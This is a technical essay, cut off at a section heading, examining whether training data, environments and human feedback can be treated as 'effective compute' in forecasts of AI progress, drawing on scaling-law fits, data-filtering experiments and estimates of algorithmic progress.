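# Can data, training environments and human feedback be counted as compute?

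## What effective compute measures, and when another input can be counted as compute

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a long text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of fragments. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

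The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three drivers of AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Many forecasts, including most of those in which AI speeds up its own development, instead track a single quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Better algorithms and better datasets both raise that multiplier. It is disputed whether everything else a model learns from can be counted in the same way. If it can, AI systems doing research inside a data centre could make up for a shortage of text or human feedback by finding software that gets more out of their chips. If not, the forecasts leave out the input most likely to run short.

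### The scaling law

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measure how well a model predicts them by its loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 14%.

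Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with more than 16 billion, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. The loss formula assumes that text is plentiful. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on more tokens than their dataset contained.

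Their published coefficients were slightly off, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt most of the data from a figure in the original paper and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty comes to 0.081 and the text penalty to 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974, at a cost of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. (The standard error on the coefficient B is more than half of B itself, so the third decimal place is good for illustration and little else.)

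The two penalties shrink separately, so spending a growing budget only on larger models is wasteful. The size penalty soon becomes tiny while the text penalty stays the same. Each budget has a best split between model size and text, which lies near 20 tokens per parameter with the corrected coefficients and changes little as the budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters as a constant times C^((a−b)/(a+b)), and since a and b are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero. With the figures above, the ratio falls by about 6% when compute grows tenfold.

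So if a developer always splits the budget between N and D in the best way, loss depends on C alone, which makes compute attractive as a single measure. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, while it describes the original experiments well, predicts less accurately as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted.

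### From a better method to effective compute

Suppose a laboratory finds a better way to train and, with the same 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, reaches a loss of 1.935 instead of 1.974. The difference in loss is hard to interpret, but the scaling law can convert it into compute. To reach 1.935 by the old method, the laboratory would have needed a model of about 167 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens, which takes 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or five times what it used. The new method therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On a graph of capability against compute, it moves the whole curve to the left by a factor of five.

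Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They wanted a "common currency" for improvements as different as teaching a model to use a calculator and having it reason step by step. They measure the performance of a model trained in the best way with compute C, then that of a model with the same compute and the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved method would need to match the second score. The gain is C′/C.

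Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute actually spent, here 5 × 5.9 × 10^23, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It is always relative to a baseline, which is the old method in this example and a base year in most forecasts. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds the idea into the scaling law. It replaces N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, each of which grows exponentially with the calendar year even if the real N and D stay the same, and calculates effective compute from their product. Under this formula, a laboratory that cleans its dataset has in effect acquired more tokens. The formula does not record what the cleaning involved or whether anyone could repeat it.

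### Why forecasters care about the number

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts that Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report on the arrival of transformative AI converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of training compute. Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model adopted this method and added the feedback from AI to AI research. The group's own model also ties the arrival of an automated coder to a required level of effective compute. These models use one quantity to represent what an AI system can do, and therefore how much it can contribute to further research.

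More effective compute gives better AI researchers, or more of them. They find better training methods, which raise effective compute again. If this feedback happens fast while the world's stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Forecasters summarize this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, r is 1 if doubling cumulative research on training methods halves the compute needed for a given capability, and 2 if it cuts that compute to a quarter.

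The threshold is 1 because progress accelerates when r is above it and slows when r is below it. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort that the same chips can supply per month. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much effort as the last, but the chips supply effort twice as fast, so the doublings come at a steady pace. At r = 2, each doubling requires only about 1.4 times as much effort as the last and takes about 0.7 times as long. At r = 0.5, each requires four times as much effort and takes twice as long. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" for acceleration and "fizzle" for slowdown.

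All of this treats efficiency gains alike, whatever their source. That would be fine if they came only from new algorithms, which an AI system doing research could in principle devise without input from outside the data centre. But Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress for its Gradient Updates newsletter, argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains. If so, the loop depends on AI systems being able to improve data as well as code.

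### The other inputs

Text is the oldest of these inputs and the easiest to count. Training environments are newer. An environment is a simulated or real setting in which a model acts, with tools, rules and a way to score the result. For example, it might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, along with tests that pass once the model has fixed the bug. Feedback is information about how good an output was. It may come from a person, from a reward model (a second model trained on human judgements to score the first model's outputs) or from a verifier (a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded). The last input is interaction with the real world, where the score comes from a source such as a chemical reaction or a customer, and the developer can't set how quickly it arrives.

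Compute can help produce data, training environments and human feedback, so the disagreement is over how much compute it takes to substitute for a given amount of each, and how far that substitution can go. "More data" can mean greater quantity, higher quality or wider coverage, a distinction that *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity is more of the same, such as further Wikipedia articles or further coding environments at the present level of difficulty. Higher quality means better examples of the same skills, such as experts' worked solutions to hard mathematical problems, or the same web pages with the junk filtered out. Wider coverage means data on skills that the collection does not yet contain. Forethought's example of a gap in coverage is a dataset full of finished financial spreadsheets, with no record of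 how an analyst builds one.

The compute-equivalent gain suits improvements in data quality rather well. The old data already teaches the skill, only less efficiently, so a larger training run on that data would usually have reached the same level. When new data improves coverage instead, there may be no such run. For example, if the old text contains nothing about operating a particular factory machine, training on it may not teach a model to operate that machine, however much compute is used. Some skills carry over from related ones, so the compute needed may be finite, but the definition doesn't guarantee that C′ exists.

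### Four conditions

An input counts as compute, in the sense that a single-number model needs, if it meets four conditions.

1. An improvement in the input has the same multiplier at every scale of training. Failure: the Transformer's advantage over an older architecture grows with compute.
2. It has the same multiplier for every capability. Failure: training on human preferences greatly improves instruction-following and leaves many other test scores where they were.
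3. There is no ceiling on replacing the input with compute. Failure: with a fixed stock of text, a larger and larger model stops improving.
4. AI and compute can expand the supply. Failure: filtering the web for its best pages uses up a stock that filtering does not replenish.

The conditions on scale and capability determine whether "the multiplier" has a definite meaning. An input may meet both conditions and still be useless to a self-improvement loop if compute can replace it only up to a point, or if each further doubling needs something that only people or the outside world can provide.

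The condition on scale has been tested most carefully, but for algorithms rather than data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that shifts the line sideways without changing its slope multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, while one that makes the line steeper gives a larger factor at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a constant. They trained small versions of the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and of the LSTM, which it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. For most of the smaller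 refinements they tested, the gain did not grow with compute.

The measured pace of progress can therefore depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the same refinement, which is worth a constant factor of two over a plain Transformer. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against plain Transformers. The developers have invented nothing new during this time and have only bought more compute. Gains of this kind would be largely missing from a software intelligence explosion, since it holds the stock of chips roughly fixed. Forethought acknowledges that if software would have progressed half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved, which could take it below 1.

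The evidence is only suggestive. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the more dramatic figures come from extending the fitted lines across several orders of magnitude. For data, the effect could even shrink as models grow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suspect that careful selection of text matters most to small models, because they have little capacity to waste.

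The condition about capabilities holds less well. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the method behind InstructGPT, which fine-tuned a language model on examples of people following instructions and then with a reward model. The gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 for some other language tasks, but there was no gain on many others. Fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned scientific dataset was worth about 5 on tests of science and engineering, and more than 67 on tests of mathematics. These are rough figures from published results, many of them lower bounds, but the differences are too large for any plausible error to explain. Patel and Han likewise expect that their multipliers for web text, which they measured on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, would be very different on coding tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*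 (2026) also reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the threshold. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for part of that fall.

An average over many tests depends on which tests are chosen, so it is better to define effective compute by the capability that matters for the purpose. Someone forecasting AI self-improvement, for example, could use skill at AI research alone. The multiplier would then be much more consistent, but it would be a poor measure of how well the resulting systems could do other work, such as running a hospital.

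Ceilings are easiest to see in the scaling law. Hold Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens fixed and let the model grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, the text penalty of 0.075 stays, and the loss never falls below 1.892. A developer who could also buy more text would get to 1.892 with about sixty times Chinchilla's compute and some ten trillion tokens. The exchange rate between compute and text therefore worsens steadily along the way, until at the floor no amount of compute buys the next improvement. (The law describes text used once. Repeating or rewriting it changes the arithmetic.)

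A multiplier estimated from the early part of such a curve does not show where the floor is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists this among the limitations of compute efficiency as a metric, because it measures how efficiently developers can reach a given level of capability, not the highest level they can reach. For example, Epoch AI notes that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can dramatically cut the training compute needed for a known capability. This shifts the curve to the left, but the curve ends at the larger model's level of ability. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling it does not let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to get a more capable model.

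An input's supply can also run out. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each newer selection is better than the last and closer to the best that the archive allows, which Patel and Han call "consumption of a finite stock". Such an input can have a respectable multiplier for years, and a forecast that extends the trend will be right until the stock is gone. The trend might continue if AI-written text replenishes the stock or automated researchers find better ways to select from it, but the past multiplier is no evidence of whether it will.

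### The case for a single number anyway

Defenders of single-number models can accept much of this and still argue that one number is enough to estimate output. Flour cannot replace an oven, but a bakery's budget allows a fair guess at how much bread it produces, because a competent baker buys the two in sensible proportions.

Suppose performance depends on any number of inputs, each with a price. For every budget M, some bundle of inputs gives the best performance, V(M). If prices are fixed, V depends only on M. This is true even if the inputs are very different and none can replace another. In the scaling law, for example, more parameters cannot fully make up for too few tokens, or the reverse, but a developer who buys both at the best ratio can forecast loss from compute alone. Environments and feedback might be treated the same way, because laboratories have bought all of these inputs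 together for years, and progress relative to their total effort has been fairly regular.

This seems to be the best argument for the single number, which may well be good enough for a forecast a year or two ahead. But the argument assumes, among other things, that buyers find the best proportions, and they don't always. Gopher, a predecessor of Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the corrected scaling law, a better split between parameters and tokens would have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Modern developers depart from the best ratio on purpose, because smaller models are cheaper to run after training. Patel and Han estimate that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for training alone.

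The best proportions must also stay the same when methods change. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A small amount of reasoning training brought large gains on hard science and mathematics questions, where the same compute spent on additional pre-training would have brought almost none. Even compute is therefore not quite a single input, and a forecaster who added up FLOP without separating the two kinds of training would have missed the jump.

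Every input must also remain for sale, in the required amount, at close to its old price. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a case where this might not hold. In a sparse model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, but the whole of Common Crawl before filtering held an estimated 240 trillion. V(M) would then be based on a bundle of inputs that nobody can buy.

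This assumption is weakest in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays roughly fixed while the labour of AI researchers multiplies many times over. Research labour becomes very cheap relative to everything the loop does not produce, such as an expert's afternoon or the result of a month-long experiment. As relative prices change, so do the proportions in which inputs are used. The historical link between total budget and performance can then hold only if the abundant inputs can substitute for the scarce ones, a question the best-proportions argument was meant to avoid.

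## Better data as a multiplier on compute

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in early 2019 on web pages linked from Reddit, cost about $43,000 to train. Nanochat, a small open model that reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, splits this factor of about 600 into 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips and 8 from better data. Nanochat's data is better because it is a curated collection of educational pages. The split is a guess that the essay offers as a sanity check. If it is roughly right, better data reduced the cost more than any other single change, and a developer using the old data would have needed eight times the compute to reach the same score.

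### Seven recipes crossed with seven text collections

Patel and Han tested the idea directly in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models on the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in details such as the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and how the model tracks word order. The collections begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection from scrapes of the whole internet, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length. Compute budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, so the largest run used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

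Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss is little use for comparing models trained on different collections of text, because some text is easier to predict and a model can have a low loss on its own collection without having learned much.

They read the multiplier off two curves. At each of five budgets they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens, and then plotted the OLMES score against compute. Take the score that the 2019 collection reaches with 10^19 FLOP. The curve for the 2025 collection first reaches that score at about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is a twelfth as much, so the multiplier for data is 12.0. The same reading for the 2019 and 2025 recipes gives 3.7. (If a newer collection is worse than the old one, its curve reaches the reference score only beyond the largest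 run, and the multiplier is an extrapolation.)

A single multiplier for data makes most sense if better text helps every recipe about equally, and it seems to. Patel and Han compared the scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding one number for the recipe to one number for the collection explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes both noise and any effect of pairing particular recipes with particular collections.

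But effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute. The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but when Patel and Han measured the whole change from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap with algorithms alone. The separate gains from the changes they tested multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. In both cases, multiplying the separately measured gains would overstate the total by a factor of nearly three.

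The experiment probably understates the value of the model recipes. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory. Little of this matters at 10^19 FLOP, where a plain recipe works well enough.

Larger experiments also find sizeable gains from data, though not always as large as twelvefold. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports training more than 500 models, most with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Its method takes practice questions from standard tests, finds web documents that resemble them, and trains a classifier to pick out similar documents from the rest of the collection. Training on the best tenth matched training on the unfiltered collection with 4.7 times the compute, and matched the best existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times the compute.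 Gundlach and colleagues reviewed an earlier comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP and note that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of one newer collection, DCLM-Baseline, claimed a tenfold gain.

### The best filter changes with the budget

Filtering discards text, which does no harm as long as enough remains to use the full compute budget. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. Its developer would have to repeat pages, with diminishing returns, or include lower-quality ones.

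Goyal and colleagues gave the first well-known warning about this in 2024, in a study of models that learn from images paired with text. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), they argued that the choice of filter must depend on the compute budget, and that models trained with a lot of compute should use less aggressive filters. They got these results when data was scarce and the model saw the same examples repeatedly.

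*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same pattern in language models that never saw a page twice. Keeping the top 3% of the text was best at 10^20 FLOP, the top 10% at around 10^22, and the top 30% at 10^23. The fitted rule is

percentage kept = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

so a developer with ten thousand times more compute should keep ten times as much of the text. If the rule held indefinitely, it would recommend no filtering at all from about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest runs today. It probably doesn't hold that far, and the paper itself suggests that a different curve may fit better as the share approaches 100%. The rule also assumes the best split between parameters and tokens. When a developer instead trains a model of fixed size on more and more text, as commercial developers tend to do, the shift towards looser filters is much slower.

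The "unfiltered" text in that experiment had already been partly cleaned. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether a large enough model needs any filter. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and half of the text. They then trained models of 15 million to a billion parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, often for many passes, and measured loss on three cleaner collections. The raw sample produced the worst models at low compute, but the best ones when the models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

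Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the training data, including documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. This made the smallest model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except with the largest amount, where it was still behind when training ended. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and that a large model can learn this connection while keeping the junk separate from real prose. Falsehoods would be different, since a model that is trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn it.

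Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate what would happen with the whole web. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text, after about one pass over the smallest sample and about ten passes over the largest. If the trend holds for all 240 trillion tokens of their copy of Common Crawl, raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP, about two thousand times the largest run they cite. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that filtering will remain worthwhile for some years.

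The multiplier of a fixed filter therefore shrinks as compute grows, reaching one at the crossover and then dropping below it. With the best available selection, the multiplier still shrinks but never falls below one, because a developer can loosen the filter as the budget grows or choose not to filter at all. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with compute.

It also makes 12.0 a doubtful guide to frontier models, as Patel and Han themselves suspect. It is less clear how quickly the gain fades. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP still scored 67.5 with selected text, against 64.9 with the full collection. If training runs stopped growing, as they roughly would in a software intelligence explosion, the gain would no longer shrink for this reason.

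### Better for which task?

The Pile was newer and larger than OpenWebText, but it did much worse in Patel and Han's experiment. Its makers aimed for variety and combined 22 sources, including biomedical papers, computer code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and training on patents may do little to help a model answer them. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs, because OpenWebText is so small.

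*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measured how much the multiplier varies when only the test changes. The table compares selected text with the full collection.

| Test | What it asks about | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 10.4 |
| PIQA | everyday physical common sense | 9.5 |
| MMLU | academic and professional subjects | 5.2 |
| WebQuestions | short factual questions | 2.8 |
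| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 1.8 |

The paper's explanation is that a filter can find the particular documents that contain some kinds of knowledge, but it can do little to concentrate the skills behind a test like Winogrande, because those come from prose in general.

Selecting data for one skill can also weaken another. When the researchers selected text to resemble HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a passage, the model scored 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. When they selected for MMLU, it scored 53.0%. Selecting text that resembled code from GitHub produced a lower average score on ten standard tests than not filtering.

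The problem remained even when the target was broad. Text chosen to match all ten standard tests gave the best average on those tests, but on 39 other tests it scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of the older filter, DCLM-Baseline. The new filter was worth about twice the compute of the old one on the ten standard tests, but its multiplier must have been below one on the other 39.

This also matters for the 12.0. People who build filters usually try several versions and keep the one that does best on standard tests, which are much like the ones in OLMES. Part of the progress from 2019 to 2025 probably comes from text that improves models in general, and part from text better suited to this kind of question. Patel and Han's experiment can't show how much comes from each.

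A filter can even change how fast a model improves with scale on a single subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove material on a subject the developer wants the model to be bad at. Suppose that, as compute C increases, loss on that subject falls in proportion to C^-a without the filter and C^-b with it, where b is smaller than a. A filtered run with compute C then matches an unfiltered run whose compute is proportional to C^(b/a). If a were 0.10 and b were 0.08, a tenfold increase in compute with the filter would improve the model on that subject only as much as a 6.3-fold increase without it. The share of compute effectively lost on that subject grows with scale, so no single multiplier can describe the filter's effect.

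### How much "algorithmic progress" is data?

Forecasters have often used "algorithmic progress" to mean all the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues that most of this improvement came from better data, and that few algorithmic changes in recent years have had a massive effect. His clearest example is the open model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older open model Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger in quantity and much closer to the skills people test.

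Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam since birth will do better on that exam than an equally gifted child who grew up in the jungle, but worse at untested jungle skills. Likewise, Llama 2 may well answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3. If the comparison is right, progress from better data is real but narrower than it looks from the scores.

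He based this view on experience, gave no detailed evidence, and proposed that someone train old and new recipes on old and new data at a fixed budget. Patel and Han's grid is close to that experiment, and its result supported his view at a small scale.

Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence on software progress for Epoch AI, calls Millidge's argument the best case he knows for data as the main driver of that progress. Ho's review also shows how uncertain the total gain from data and algorithms is. The table gives the main estimates he collected of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, mostly in pre-training. They come from two of his own collaborations, from Scher, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

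| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |

Including error bars, the estimates in the review range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, and he puts an 80% chance on the figure being between 2× and 50×.

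All of these estimates are inferred from models that companies happened to release, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. The simplest method is to compare models of similar ability and measure how fast their training compute fell over time. With few models, the result can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which implies an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million, times per year. More elaborate statistical models have other problems. In a 2024 estimate, Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

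If efficiency improved 10× a year, it would have increased a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' fairly similar architectures, and considers two explanations.

Ho thinks Millidge's strongest evidence on data concerns text written by other models, and distillation in particular. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, for about 3% of its training compute. But this figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. When forecasters count only the small model's training, the transfer of ability looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho is not fully convinced that such gains explain the trend in efficiency, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

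The other explanation is that a few old innovations become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments and estimates account for a factor of 3,360. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 when they extrapolate their curves to 2023 compute levels. Correcting the balance between parameters and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

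This leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible cause, along with better tokenizers, a long tail of small innovations and error in their extrapolation. They ran no experiments on datasets, and Fogelson, a co-author, has said they do not claim that data must explain the gap.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss, which largely misses the advantage of training on text that suits a particular test. Their biggest gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, a change that Patel and Han's comparison excludes because their oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer. The two studies roughly agree on later changes to the model, since both find only single-digit gains in small training runs. The Transformer could easily account for most of the fall in loss since 2012,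 and data for most of the rise in test scores since 2019. Ho thinks both causes matter but neither fully explains the numbers. He finds data the better explanation for the recent period in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute.

The growing value of old innovations can distort a forecast, by an amount that depends on the baseline. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with LSTMs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train with the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods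 would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models.

But Davidson's correction leaves data inside the estimate. If the 2026 methods include a better text collection, both the 3.3 and 2.5 figures include its effect. Such a figure measures how much less compute a developer needs after a year in which everything else changed: the algorithms, the choice of web pages, the human experts who wrote examples, and the larger models whose outputs went into the training text.

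The newest evidence is the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI has published. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute, better algorithms or more training text that resembles OpenAI's code could each have caused this, and the loss curve alone doesn't distinguish between them either.

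The mixture matters a great deal for the returns to software research, r, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict next year's models. Forecasters commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and data supplies about two thirds of this in logarithmic terms, as the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 implies. Then data contributes a factor of about 4.5 a year and algorithms about 2.2. If the gains from data stopped, as they might once developers have found the best pages in Common Crawl, and research effort grew as before, r would fall to roughly a third, so an estimate of 2 would become 0.7. The two-thirds share comes from tiny models and easy tests, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

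## How far compute can replace missing text

A developer who has already trained a model on the best web pages can still use more compute on them. The simplest way is to train on the same pages several times. The developer can also have a language model rewrite each page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, and train on both versions. Fresh tokens are pieces of text that are new to the model, while derived tokens are repeats or rewrites of text the developer already has. If derived tokens were as useful for training as fresh ones, developers could make up for any shortage of text by using more compute.

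Compute is growing much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for the compute developers use for pre-training.

### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

To simulate a future data shortage, Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, roughly two thousand books' worth. They then asked how good a model anyone could train on it with unlimited compute.

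The first experiments used the standard recipe, which is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both steps helped up to a point. Beyond it, the models overfitted, which means they memorized the training text and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was about 3.75, and more compute could not lower it.

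Much of the trouble came from using too little weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes memorization harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models here was 3.2. Once Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models were always better, and the loss fell smoothly towards a limit of 3.43. They estimated this limit by fitting a curve to the losses of four model sizes and extending it to an infinitely large model.

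Ensembles did better still. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained on the same text from different random starting points. One explanation for the improvement is that each model picks up different patterns in the text. With 300-million-parameter members, the estimated loss for an infinitely large ensemble was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when the members made more passes over the text with weaker weight decay, which made each one overfit slightly more. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

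An infinite ensemble can't be built, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models already gave a 3.75-fold data saving. In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Part of the gain came from using smaller training batches, which alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

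So compute can replace a good deal of text, far more than the standard recipe suggests. But even with infinite compute, the best method only lowers the loss from 3.75 to 3.17. The fitted curves put the loss with unlimited text at about 1.9, so compute closes only about a third of the gap.

The floor depends on the method. Using compute better lowered it from 3.43 to 3.17 without any new text, and automated researchers could presumably find more such methods. But each method multiplies the value of the text only once. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep the best split between parameters and tokens, they need about twice as much text every year. A method that needs only a fifth as much text would cover a little over two years of that growth.

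The saving may also change with scale. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate under all their recipes. This implies a constant saving, but 1.6 billion tokens is less than 0.05% of DCLM-Baseline.

### An exchange rate for repeated text

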